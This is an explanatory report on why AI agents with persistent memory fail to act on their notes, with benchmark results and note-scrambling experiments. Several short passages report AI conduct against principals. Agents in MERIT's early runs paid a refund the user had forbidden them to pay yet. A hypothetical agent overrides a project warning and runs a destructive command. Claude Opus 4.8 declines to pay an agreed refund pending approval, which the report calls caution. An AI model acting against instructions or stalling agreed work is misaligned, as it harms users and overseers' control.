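# Why AI agents fail to act on their own notes and memories

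## How an agent's notes are written, stored and read back

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action through a tool, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and chooses its next action. Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, including facts about a project, the habits of the person they work for, and lessons from past failures. The lessons are meant to stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it often repeats the mistake anyway. Sometimes the agent never received the note, and sometimes it received the note but didn't act on it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how notes are written, where they are stored, and how they are read back.

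### Why an agent forgets

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, and using the model afterwards doesn't change them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats memory as what lets such a static model adapt at all. A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can produce without a text to consult. This includes the fact that `make` builds software, but it cannot include the fact that one option of `make` does damage in a particular company's project.

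An agent's notes can reach the model only as text in its context window, which is all the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output: instructions, the conversation so far, files it has opened and the output of commands. The model does not retain even the last turn of a conversation, so software called the harness sends the conversation back to it each time. The harness also runs the agent's loop, loads files and selects what the model sees. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest harness in the study has about 100 lines of code.

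When a session ends, the harness normally discards the context window, along with whatever the agent had worked out. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the episodic contract and points out that it is convenient for designers because it makes the past irrelevant. It is less convenient for users, as an example from UT Austin's teaching slides *Repository memory* shows. On a Monday, an agent writes a line of code that looks up a project's root folder and gets back a path that Python on Windows cannot use. The user explains the problem, and the repair takes forty minutes, with one wrong fix and one revert. On Wednesday, in a new session on the same project, the agent gets a different request and writes the same faulty line.

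An agent can also lose information within a session. As the context window fills up, most harnesses have a model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent Claude Code that instructions given only in conversation may be lost during compaction.

The remedy is to keep text outside the window and put it back later. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the arrangement as two equations:

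a_t = π_θ(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

Here x_t is the input the agent has just received, g_t is its current goals and M_t is its stored notes. R reads from the notes, and the model π, with weights θ, chooses the action a_t. U then updates the notes using o_t, the feedback from the environment, and r_t, any reward signal. The weights θ have no time index because they stay fixed while the agent works. Anything the agent learns on the job therefore has to be written to M and retrieved by R before it can affect which action π chooses.

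### Where the notes sit

Here, a note is any text an agent stores for later use. The simplest way to bring notes back is the always-loaded file, a memory or instruction file that the harness puts into the context window at the start of every session. Claude Code has two. People write CLAUDE.md, which holds build commands, conventions and standing rules, and the agent keeps its own notes in a folder with an index, MEMORY.md. According to Anthropic, a CLAUDE.md at the top of the project loads whole unless it exceeds 4 MiB, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md load, whichever limit comes first. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses files named AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts with the user's global file, then takes at most one file per folder from the top of the project down to its working folder, joins them in that order, and stops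 adding files at 32 KiB by default.

Loading every note in every session makes it nearly certain that the agent receives a given note, but that note then takes up space even in the many sessions where it is irrelevant. UT Austin teaches students to think of loaded notes as a burden on all future sessions.

A retrieved store is a collection of notes from which only those selected by a search enter the context window, so the rest take up no space there. A typical example is Google's Memory Bank, a service for developers who build agents. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, a language model extracts facts from past conversations, merges them with the facts already stored, and saves each as a short self-contained statement. To retrieve them, the developer's software sends a query, such as the user's latest message. The service turns the query and the stored facts into embeddings,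 lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other. It then returns the facts closest to the query, three by default according to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*. The software can then insert these into the prompt, and the agent does not see the others.

In the last arrangement, the agent must choose to open its notes. Anthropic offers developers a tool that gives Claude a folder, /memories, in which it can list, read, write and delete files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* includes a sample exchange in which a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. Claude lists the folder and finds two files, one for customer-service guidelines and one for refund policies. It opens only the guidelines, which brings their text into the context window. If the ticket turned out to concern a refund, Claude would have to think to go back and open the other file. To make Claude more likely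 to check the folder in the first place, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction, in capitals, to view the memory directory before doing anything else.

Products mix these forms. Claude Code loads its index and leaves the agent to open the detailed files. In VS Code, how notes are stored and loaded depends on which harness the user has picked. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* describes one harness that recalls relevant facts from a cloud service when a session starts, and an older one that keeps files on the user's machine and loads the first 200 lines of the user's general preferences. Whether a note reaches the next session can therefore depend on the setup, even when the note and the model that saved it are the same.

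### Logs and lessons

Notes can also be either raw or condensed. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of a past attempt, including the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. Condensed experience is a lesson, rule or summary drawn from past attempts. In Du's example, three raw records of a user correcting the date format, on January 5, January 12 and February 1, are condensed into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

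Agents turn raw records into condensed notes through reflection, in which an agent reviews an attempt and writes itself a lesson. Later they may also merge or rewrite stored notes into fewer, more general ones, which is called consolidation. A condensed note is short, so it takes few tokens to load and is easy to spot. But it is also an interpretation, and if the agent misread what happened, the next session gets only the misreading. A raw record keeps the evidence, but the one relevant line is hard to find among hundreds of others.

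Some projects keep current rules and the reasons for them in separate files. In the Texas course, AGENTS.md loads every time and holds the current rule about root folders. The reasons for the rule are in a dated archive, HISTORY.md, which also notes that the obvious repair brings the bug back. Agents search the archive only when they need those reasons.

### Five steps from a lesson to an action

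In an invented example, a software project has a command, `make clean-all`, that deletes a folder of generated files which the build needs and cannot recreate. An agent runs it while trying to fix a different error, and the build breaks. A developer explains the mistake, and the agent restores the folder. The lesson is simply that `make clean-all` breaks the build, so agents should use `make clean` instead. Some weeks later, an agent in a new session gets an error caused by out-of-date files, which programmers usually fix by deleting everything and rebuilding.

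The lesson can help only if the agent wrote it down correctly. The agent may have saved nothing. Claude Code lets the model judge what will be useful later, and Anthropic says it skips debugging fixes because it can derive them from the code. A lesson about a build command is similar enough that it might be skipped too. Codex generates its memories in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it skips short sessions and waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, so a session that starts a few minutes later may not have the note. The agent may also save the wrong thing. In the example, it might record that the build is unreliable and needs a second try, which is a fairly natural reading of what it saw.

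A stored note can be lost or altered before the agent needs it. GitHub deletes any fact that its assistant Copilot has not used for 28 days, so a warning about a command that comes up every other month would be gone before it was needed again. Consolidation can damage notes more subtly. Ding and colleagues note that a merged summary can do well on tests of general recall and yet lack the exact name or date that a later action depends on. For example, if "Never run `make clean-all`" becomes "take care with cleaning commands", an agent could follow the new note and still run the command. A note can also be kept too long. If somebody repairs the command, agents may keep avoiding it because of the old warning. To guard against outdated notes, Copilot stores each fact about a project with a pointer to the supporting code and checks the pointer before using the fact.

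A note that exists on disk may still never enter the context window. When a retrieved store misses a note, the query is probably the cause. Du observes that what the user has just typed is often a poor search term. The question "Why did that crash?", for instance, resembles many sentences more closely than it resembles the log of the crash. In the example, the user writes that the page still shows the old menu. That message doesn't resemble a warning about `make clean-all`, so the search returns three other notes. Scope can also cause a miss. Google Cloud considers only memories whose scope matches the request exactly, so a fact filed under a user and an agent's name does not come back for a request that gives only the user. Notes in always-loaded files can be missed too. The warning may be on line 201 of MEMORY.md, past the part that is loaded. Or a developer may add a private CLAUDE.local.md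 to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, after which Claude Code, by default, no longer reads AGENTS.md for that developer. Where the agent must open its notes itself, it may not do so.

If the warning reaches the context window, the agent still has to notice it among instructions, code and pages of command output. Observers can't see a model notice something, but they can check whether the agent mentions the note in its reasoning or can repeat it when asked. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* likens the constraint to an "attention budget". Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the design that current language models share, every token can affect every other. A text of n tokens therefore has n² pairwise relations, and Anthropic's engineers argue that the model captures these less well as n grows. For the same reason, the company advises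 keeping a CLAUDE.md under 200 lines. An agent that fails to notice the warning appears to have forgotten it. It runs the command, then quotes the warning and apologises when the user objects.

Last, the model has to follow the note, and nothing in the memory system forces it to. Anthropic describes memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", and adds that where two instructions contradict each other Claude may pick one arbitrarily. A note can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. In the example, what the model learned about stale files favours a full clean. The agent may write in its reasoning that the project warns against `make clean-all`, decide that this case is different, and run it. Developers who cannot accept that risk use a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point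 and that can block the command whatever the model decides.

In Du's equations, U covers writing and keeping notes, and R covers fetching them. Noticing a note and letting it guide the agent's actions both happen inside π, where a developer has no log to read.

### The example in numbers

The figures below are made up and only illustrate how the steps combine. Each is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

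| Step | Illustrative chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the right lesson | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The note survives until the agent needs it | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| The note enters the context window | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| The agent notices it | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| The note governs the action | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Every step succeeds at least 80% of the time, but the lesson still works only about half the time. With five equally reliable steps, each would have to succeed about 98% of the time for the lesson to work 90% of the time.

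Repairing one link has a limited effect. A perfect search would raise the total from 52% to 65%. Moving the note into an always-loaded file also makes fetching certain, but if the longer file lowers the chance of noticing the note from 0.90 to 0.75, the total rises only to 55%.

The ignore rate is narrower. It is the share of cases in which the agent's action did not use the right note, counting only cases where that note was in the context window. Here the ignore rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or about 24%, while the chain as a whole fails 48% of the time for the same agent.

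The chance of at least one failure grows with repetition, because the agent writes the note once but has to fetch, notice and follow it every time the temptation comes up. If that happens in three separate sessions, and we treat them as independent, the agent follows the note in all three only about 20% of the time.

### Which steps the evidence can observe

Task benchmarks give an agent something to remember, then a job in which it matters, and score the job. The score reflects the whole chain, but designers can separate failed fetches from later failures if they also log what the search returned. They also need to compare the score with that of an agent that has no notes. Suppose such an agent would avoid `make clean-all` 30% of the time anyway, by luck or habit. On the made-up figures, the agent with notes would then avoid it about 67% of the time, and anyone who saw only the 67% would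 overestimate how much the notes helped.

Experiments that tamper with an agent's notes put the altered text directly into its context window, so they don't test how notes are written, stored or retrieved. They measure experience faithfulness, the degree to which changing the content of the notes changes what the agent does. If its behavior stays the same, the agent either missed the altered text or noticed it but didn't let it guide its actions, and the experiment alone can't show which. Laboratory experiments on knowledge conflicts come closer to separating the two. Researchers give a model a short passage that contradicts what it learned in training, with little other text to distract it, so the result mostly shows whether the model follows text it has noticed.

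Trials of self-written lessons start with the writing step, which researchers can examine directly by comparing the note an agent writes after a failure with what actually went wrong. Longer trials, in which the agent rewrites its lessons over many tasks, also let them examine the keeping step. In either case, success on the next attempt still depends on all five steps.

Observing deployed agents gives the best evidence about whether they fetched their notes. Claude Code, for example, can log which instruction files load, when and why, and the session record shows what the agent did next. But observers can tell that an agent noticed a note only if it mentions the note, and they have no identical session without the file for comparison. Trials of remedies change one step, such as by improving search or adding a hook that blocks the command, and researchers infer from the final result how much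 that step had been hurting performance.

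## Benchmarks that test whether a remembered fact changes an action

The first widely used benchmarks for long-term memory tested recall. LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) consists of long invented conversations between two people, with questions about what they said. *ENGRAM* (2025) reports that it has ten conversations of about 600 turns each, in up to 32 sessions. Researchers usually score 1,540 of the questions, and *ContextFact* (2026) counts 841 of these as needing only a single fact. LongMemEval (Wu et al., 2025) has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, including 78 about facts that changed over the course of the chats.

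Current models are good at answering questions about past conversations, even without an elaborate memory system. In *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 90% of a LongMemEval sample correctly when it could search the raw conversations. But a system that can answer almost every question about the past may still fail to use that information when it acts.

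According to *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026), a question reveals that the system needs a stored fact, and often which one. For example, "What messaging platform does the team use?" points to a fact about platforms. An agent that has to post an update in the team's channel gets no such hint and must realise for itself that there is something to look up.

*Keep It InMind* (2026) tests whether memory systems retrieve a fact when a request doesn't ask for it directly. Its tests give a system a fact, such as a user's tree-nut allergy, followed by 38 sessions about other things. Most systems could still state the fact almost perfectly when asked. But when a request needed the fact only indirectly, the search brought it into the context window in 0.8% to 12% of runs, depending on the system and the embedding model. One system that could recall the allergy when asked still recommended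 macarons, which contain almonds.

DolphinBench uses 600 tasks instead of questions. In one, a simulated chief executive mentions going to the Blue Bottle café when out early enough. Later the executive says, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup," and the agent passes only if it orders from Blue Bottle. Rathi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on each candidate task twice with the relevant old messages and twice without them. They kept the task only if the model passed both runs with the messages and failed both runs without them.

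GPT-5.6 Luna completed every task when it was given the right messages. When it had to rely on its own memory of about 500,000 tokens of messages per simulated user, it completed 66% of the tasks with its harness's built-in memory and 71% with the best add-on, Mem0, which is made by the company Rathi and colleagues work for. Most of its failures therefore probably arose before it had to act on the facts, when it was writing, keeping, fetching or noticing them. Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, completed 26% with built-in memory and 36% with the best add-on. Nobody had checked whether it could do all the tasks when given the facts, so it is harder to tell at which step it failed.

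### How MERIT works

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of whether agents act on facts they have been given. Its benchmark, MERIT, puts an agent through short series of sessions in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. In a plant session, a simulated user tells the agent a fact, such as the size of an agreed refund, and forbids it to act on the fact yet. An update session may change the fact. In a probe session, the agent gets a task that requires the fact, such as paying the refund. Other sessions need no memory, and agents without memory completed 83% to 100% of those, so the tasks themselves are not hard.

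MERIT has two safeguards against success without memory. When it generates a task, an automatic leak check confirms that the fact appears neither in the probe session's inputs nor in the starting database. MERIT also counts a probe as a success only if the required change happens during the probe itself. Mishra and Mishra added this rule after early runs in which some agents paid the refund prematurely, during the plant session, and the probe was counted as a success because the refund was already in place. With both safeguards, agents without memory completed no probes in the pilot study.

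Mishra and Mishra compared six memory conditions:

- no memory;
- full transcripts of all earlier sessions;
- a retrieved store, searched by embeddings;
- a summary that a language model rewrites after every session;
- a fact store, in which a new value overwrites the old one;
- a hybrid of the fact store and the search.

The probes come in three tiers. An easy probe needs one fact. A medium probe needs several, all of which must appear in the agent's tool calls. A hard probe needs a fact that has changed since the agent first received it, so only the latest value is correct.

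The study covers 23,440 sessions, which cost $42.57 in model fees. The pilot used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 9,940 of them. The other 13,500 repeated the tests with gpt-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Why search fails on facts that change

On easy probes, every kind of memory raised success by at least 55 percentage points. On hard probes, results differed by kind of memory. The table shows the share of hard probes that each agent completed in the larger run. The figures for gpt-4.1-mini are averages over three repetitions.

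| Memory | Domain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Customer support | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Search | IT operations | 95% | 45% | 38% |
| Search | Personal assistance | 30% | 60% | 37% |
| Rewritten summary | Customer support | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Rewritten summary | IT operations | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Rewritten summary | Personal assistance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
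| Fact store | Customer support | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Fact store | IT operations | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Fact store | Personal assistance | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Similarity search doesn't account for when a note was written. Suppose a customer and the agent agree on a $40 refund and later lower it to $25. Both notes are about the same refund, so their embeddings are about equally close to the query, and the search returns both. In MERIT, the agent can't tell from the retrieved text which note came later.

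A fact store avoids the problem because the $25 replaces the $40 when the agent saves it. A rewritten summary generally avoids it too, because the model normally keeps only the current amount. Full transcripts contain both amounts, but in order, and all three models completed every hard probe with them. The hybrid did worse than the fact store alone in all three domains of the pilot because its search retrieved the old values.

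When Mishra and Mishra replaced keyword matching with embeddings, success on hard probes rose by 10 to 25 points, but search still did much worse than the alternatives. Its success rate also varied widely between runs, with three repetitions using the same model in customer support giving 45%, 90% and 75%.

Overwriting works only if the agent extracts the right fact. In IT operations, replacing hand-written extraction rules with a language model cut the fact store's success on medium probes from 100% to 40%. Overwriting can also remove an old value that the agent still needs. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on a phone, compares memories that stop at an earlier date with memories that run up to the moment of the task. The longer memories improved success on tasks about the phone's current state but reduced it on tasks about its past.

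### What the ignore rate counts

In the pilot's hard tier, the search put the latest value into the context window in 55 probes, and the agent acted on it in 30. That gives the ignore rate:

ignore rate = (55 − 30) / 55 = 25 / 55 ≈ 0.45

The success rates in this tier are all multiples of 5%, which implies 20 probes per domain and 60 in total. On that count, the search missed the latest value in about five probes, and in another 25 the agent had the value but did not act on it. Checking only whether the search found the value would have given this memory a score of over 90%, although the agent completed half of the probes.

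With only 55 cases, chance alone allows a true rate between about 33% and 58%, if we treat the cases as independent. MERIT may also overstate the rate, because its automatic tracer searches the agent's tool calls for the exact value and can miss one that the agent has reformatted. A person who labelled 100 sessions without seeing the tracer's output agreed with it on 93. In the other seven, the person marked use and the tracer did not. If the tracer missed use equally often among the 55 cases, the ignore rate would be about 38%. But the number of completed probes, which MERIT gets from the database and not from the tracer, also comes to 30, so the tracer probably missed little in this tier.

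A bigger problem is that "ignore" may be the wrong word for many of the 25 cases. The old and new values were side by side in the retrieved text, so the agent may have chosen wrongly between two notes. Mishra and Mishra found agents that averaged the values, asked the user about them, or picked the old one. An agent that picks the old refund has followed the wrong note, and asking which amount is right is quite sensible.

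The medium probes with full transcripts are better evidence that agents neglect facts they hold. Nothing changes in that tier, so the agent can't confuse an outdated value with the right one, and the transcripts contain everything it needs. Even so, the ignore rate reached 50% in the worst domain. In customer support, the agent completed only 60% of these probes, compared with 100% in IT operations and 95% in personal assistance. Agents tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the task and leave out the rest. MERIT counts a probe as ignored if the agent misses even one fact, so the 50% includes probes where the agent used most of what it knew.

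These ignore rates all come from gpt-4.1-mini, which is far behind current models. Mishra and Mishra also ran Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, on the hard customer-support probes. It completed 75% of them with search and 100% with full transcripts, a rewritten summary or a fact store. So the weakness on changed facts persists in a newer model, at least in one domain and on a small number of probes.

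In the same check, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75% of the probes when given full transcripts, while the other models completed all of them. The session records show that it quoted the remembered amount but declined to pay it. It explained that the changed refund was based only on what the user had said in earlier chats, and it asked for a supervisor's approval. Its lower score here therefore reflects caution about the source of a fact rather than a failure of memory.

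### Comparing memory with plain search, or with none

MERIT shows that some memory is much better than none when the task depends on memory. He et al. use a stricter test, asking whether notes are worth building when an agent could search the raw conversations instead. For each question, they count a memory benefit if the notes lead to a right answer and plain search does not, and a memory tax if the reverse is true. The memory's net value is the benefit minus the tax.

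On LongMemEval, all eleven memory systems tested scored below plain search with each of three models. With Qwen3.6-27B, for example, plain search scored 81.4% and the systems scored between 58.8% and 79.4%. On two other benchmarks with more complex questions, a few systems scored higher than plain search, but never by more than 3.9 points.

Some of the problem arises when the system writes its notes. He et al. traced individual facts from the conversations into the notes and found that one system, PlugMem, kept about 80% of them intact. Some arises later, when the system searches its notes. Systems often split a fact across several notes, mixed it with unrelated material or rephrased it, so the search needed more attempts to find it.

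Models also failed when they were given the right text, and they failed more often when they had to draw an inference from it. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 92.8% of the questions in LongMemEval and 69.7% of those in PersonaMem-v2, where users reveal their preferences only indirectly.

*Memory Tax* mostly tests question answering, so it provides little evidence about whether agents act on what they remember. Its agent tasks used only one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. On web tasks, condensed experience could beat a plain search over raw experience, but several memory systems did worse than plain search on tool-calling tasks.

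*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of the same model with and without memory on existing agent benchmarks. The memory tested is mostly compaction within a long session, so the results are less informative about notes kept between sessions. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.8% with or without memory, while the weaker GPT-OSS-120B fell from 22.3% to 19.1% with memory. Xu and colleagues explain that a coding agent can reread the files, which hold most of its progress.

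Summaries appeared to help more in customer-service dialogues, where early commitments are hard to recover. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50.0% without memory and 58.7% with summaries. However, in a second comparison on the same 288 tasks, it scored 57.6% without memory, so the baseline differed between comparisons by almost as much as the apparent gain.

MemGym also shows why a benchmark needs a run without notes. In one of its tests, a model has to combine findings from scientific documents. At first, leading models scored 70% to 85% without notes because they could answer from what they had learned in training. After Xu and colleagues replaced the names and numbers with invented ones, scores without notes fell to nearly zero.

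### Counting repeated mistakes

When an agent reads about `make clean-all` and runs it anyway, a success rate does not show that it repeated a mistake. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts repeats directly. In its 2,554 episodes, set in simulated homes, the agent receives a history of earlier activity and then a task that depends on it. In one kind of episode, an earlier attempt to open the top drawer failed because it was locked, so the agent should now use the bottom one. In another, a book has moved from the bed to the desk, and the agent should look for it there.

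For a group of N episodes, the error recurrence rate is

ERR = (1/N) Σ min(1, E_i / max(1, K_i))

where E_i is the number of distinct repeated errors in episode i, and K_i is the number of decisions in that episode that depend on memory. If an agent faces four such decisions and makes one repeated error, the episode scores 0.25. The minimum caps each episode at 1, and the maximum prevents division by zero. Repeated errors include going to an outdated location, retrying an action that is known to fail, and breaking a rule that earlier corrections had taught.

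| Model | Success, all episodes | Error recurrence, all episodes | Error recurrence, changed objects | Error recurrence, failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 21.3% | 34.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 27.1% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.3% | 38.8% | 63.6% | 17.5% |

As in MERIT, changed facts cause the most trouble. The models had the whole written history and the latest image in their context windows, so failed search cannot be the reason. Models repeated known failed actions less often, but avoiding a mistake did not guarantee success, because an agent can avoid a failed action without ever trying the alternative. GPT-5.4-mini had an error recurrence rate of only 17.5% on those episodes but completed only 19.0% of them.

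Liang and colleagues also examined 400 of GPT-5.4-mini's failures. In 61.3% of them, the failure began when the model acted on a belief that its history contradicted. They used a separate category for cases in which the model misinterpreted or failed to use the history, but the two categories are hard to tell apart when the model had the same text available in both.

Liang and colleagues also built a memory system that keeps the latest known state of each object, a log of past actions and their outcomes, and selected images of each room. It cut GPT-5.4-mini's error recurrence rate on changed objects from 63.6% to 35.0%. Another system, TeleMem, cut it to 17.2%, but with TeleMem the model repeated known failed actions more than twice as often as before, at a rate of 37.3%. Evidently, a memory system can track where objects are and still fail to preserve a usable record of what went wrong.

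### Coding agents in late 2026

In the largest recent test, Xu, Li and Xu (*Delivered, Not Used*, 2026) recorded 8,000 attempts with three memory systems, one of them in two versions. The agent used gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, and worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. It solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of the problems with memory and 73.0% without.

A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then read the records and judged each note that had reached the agent. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the notes in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system. The agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant notes, meaning that it did not act on them, open a fuller version or mention them. About half of these unused notes in two of the systems, and 90% in the third, contained information that the agent did not already have.

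These shares are higher than MERIT's ignore rate but less alarming. An agent cannot complete a MERIT probe without the note, whereas gpt-6-luna solved almost three-quarters of these problems with no notes. It loses nothing by ignoring a good tip for a bug it can fix anyway. The judge found that of the 714 notes the model acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and the rest had no effect or no clear effect.

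An agent may also follow only part of a note. In one attempt, a note described how to fix two errors. The agent fixed one, decided to leave the other alone despite the note's advice, and failed the task.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) suggests that some notes go unused because they are badly written. The benchmark has 111 coding tasks, each paired with a lesson from the same project that had helped a reference model. When five other models received these lessons directly, their success changed by 0 to 4.5 points, and none of the gains was large enough to rule out chance. When four memory systems had to build notes from the project's history and find the right one themselves, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and memory system did no better than the model alone.

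For 231 cases in which memory made the results worse, a script compared the supplied note with the useful lesson and recorded the earliest point of failure:

| Earliest point of failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The relevant history never entered the store | 16.0% |
| The search returned an unrelated note | 1.3% |
| The note drew on relevant history but had lost or buried the fix | 69.3% |
| The note was good, but the attempt failed anyway | 13.4% |

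Two other models labelled the same cases and often disagreed with the script about whether a note was unrelated or just badly written. But in every labelling, these two causes together accounted for at least 62% of the cases.

When memory records hurt performance, their length was probably the main cause. On one task, a memory system supplied a 334-line record of a different bug, and a model that had solved the task in all four attempts without memory failed all four with it. The useful lesson for that task was five lines long. Deleting random lines from such records helped nearly as much as deleting the lines that looked like misplaced instructions. The tests did not include any GPT or Claude models.

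Strong agents seem to consult their memory when a task requires it. In *Recall or Recheck?*, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 98% to 99% of the tasks that needed past facts, and their failures came mainly from searches that returned incomplete information. A smaller model, UI-Venus-2-9B, skipped its memory in 22% of the tasks that depended only on past facts, and it failed every task where it skipped this step.

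### Why the scores leave the cause open

A benchmark's design heavily affects where failures appear to occur. In MERIT's hard tier, the search rarely missed the right value. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports almost the opposite for FLAN-T5-large, an old, small model tested with a deliberately limited memory. The needed fact never reached the model for 52.7% of questions, and the model had the fact but answered wrongly for 12.7%. Neither result estimates how often a deployed agent fails at each step, because the benchmark designers chose how much the memory could hold and how many similar notes competed for a place in the context window.

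Researchers cannot tell from a failed task why the agent failed, even when they know it received the right note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may overlook a record, misjudge where it applies, or follow it when it no longer holds. Leaving a note unused can also be correct. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which a stored preference should have no influence, such as questions about objective facts.

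Success doesn't necessarily show that the notes helped, either. In the gpt-6-luna study, 71 attempts with memory solved problems that the agent had failed in all four runs without it. The judge found a helpful note in only six of these attempts, and in 64 the agent hadn't acted on any note. Runs without memory differed from each other by about as many problems as they differed from runs with memory, so most of these successes were probably luck.

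An agent may behave differently just because its context window contains more text. *VibeMemBench* includes a control in which three of the models received a passage of everyday sentences with no software content. One of them, glm-5, normally took about 77 steps per task, but took 10.9 fewer with the useful lesson and 7.8 fewer with the irrelevant passage. For deepseek-v4-pro, the irrelevant passage saved slightly more steps than the lesson did. To test whether an agent uses the content of its notes, researchers have to leave a note in place and change its content.

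## Experiments that scramble or replace an agent's notes

If an agent relies on a note, changing the note's content should change what the agent does. Suppose a researcher replaces the warning about `make clean-all` with a sentence about office parking. An agent that was following the warning should now run the command more often. If it runs the command as often as before, something other than the warning was stopping it.

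Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied this test to four memory systems in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026). They found that agents depend on raw records of past attempts, but scrambling condensed lessons often changes very little. They conclude that agents often disregard or misread such lessons. The results are consistent across many models but also fit other explanations.

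### Four memory systems and nine environments

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that practises on training tasks and retries the ones it fails. A language model compares failed and successful attempts and keeps a list of lessons, where it can add, edit, upvote or downvote each one. On a new task, the agent gets the whole list, plus records of the most similar tasks it has completed.

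In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model keeps one short document of strategies and code and revises it from problem to problem without seeing the right answers. The version Zhao and colleagues tested also looks up the three most similar past problems and the model's answers to them.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores only lessons. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes lessons from it, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. A search picks the lessons for the next task. The last system, G-Memory, is for teams of agents. It stores lessons and two sets of records, one collected in advance and one that the team builds up as it works.

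The nine environments cover four kinds of work:

- answering or checking questions of fact (HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and the engineering part of MMLU-Pro);
- mathematics (the AIME 2024 competition and Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24);
- household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld);
- using websites (WebArena and WebShop).

Zhao and colleagues ran each system on some of these, using 13 models in all, from the very small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

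### Seven ways to alter the notes

The examples below come from a task in which the agent must find out how a Russian grand duke's wife died. In the original record, an agent compares two people's dates of death by searching for each person. The original lessons are to check exact names and refine searches that fail.

| Notes | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Empty | The heading "Here are some examples" stays, with nothing under it |
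| Records | Shuffle | The final answer comes before the searches that led to it |
| Records | Irrelevant | A question about a person's birthplace, then searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes" |
| Lessons | Empty | The sentence introducing the lessons stays, with no lessons |
| Lessons | Corrupt | Error codes replace or interrupt some of the words |
| Lessons | Irrelevant | "Literature contains various genres and styles." |
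| Lessons | Filler | Rows of dots, dollar signs and asterisks |

Zhao and colleagues also ran the agents with a whole section missing, including its heading.

Some changes to lessons are milder than those to records. The irrelevant record is a bad example as well as an unrelated one, because "yes" cannot answer a question about a birthplace. The corrupted lesson, in contrast, contains error codes, but its advice is still clear: look up the exact name to avoid confusing two people. An agent that does equally well with this version may have ignored the codes and followed the advice. The irrelevant and filler versions are better tests because they contain no useful advice.

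### Records matter more than lessons

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o running ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Success fell on most tasks when they removed the agents' records or replaced them with irrelevant ones, but altering the lessons usually made little difference. The contrast was especially large for G-Memory on ALFWorld, which has 134 tasks. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, the agent team completed 78.4% of the tasks with its notes intact. Replacing the records collected in advance with irrelevant ones lowered that to 47.8%, or 41 fewer tasks, while replacing the lessons with filler lowered it to 77.6%, or one fewer task. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agent team's own records cut success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

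The records might have drawn attention away from the lessons. ReasoningBank has no records, so it provides a way to test this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on four WebArena sites, removing the lessons section lowered success on every site. But corrupted or irrelevant lessons and filler did little harm, and sometimes the agent did slightly better with them. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro gave similar results.

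Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models completed more tasks but were about as insensitive to changes in their lessons as the smaller ones. Each model had written its own lessons, so the larger models should have had better ones to use.

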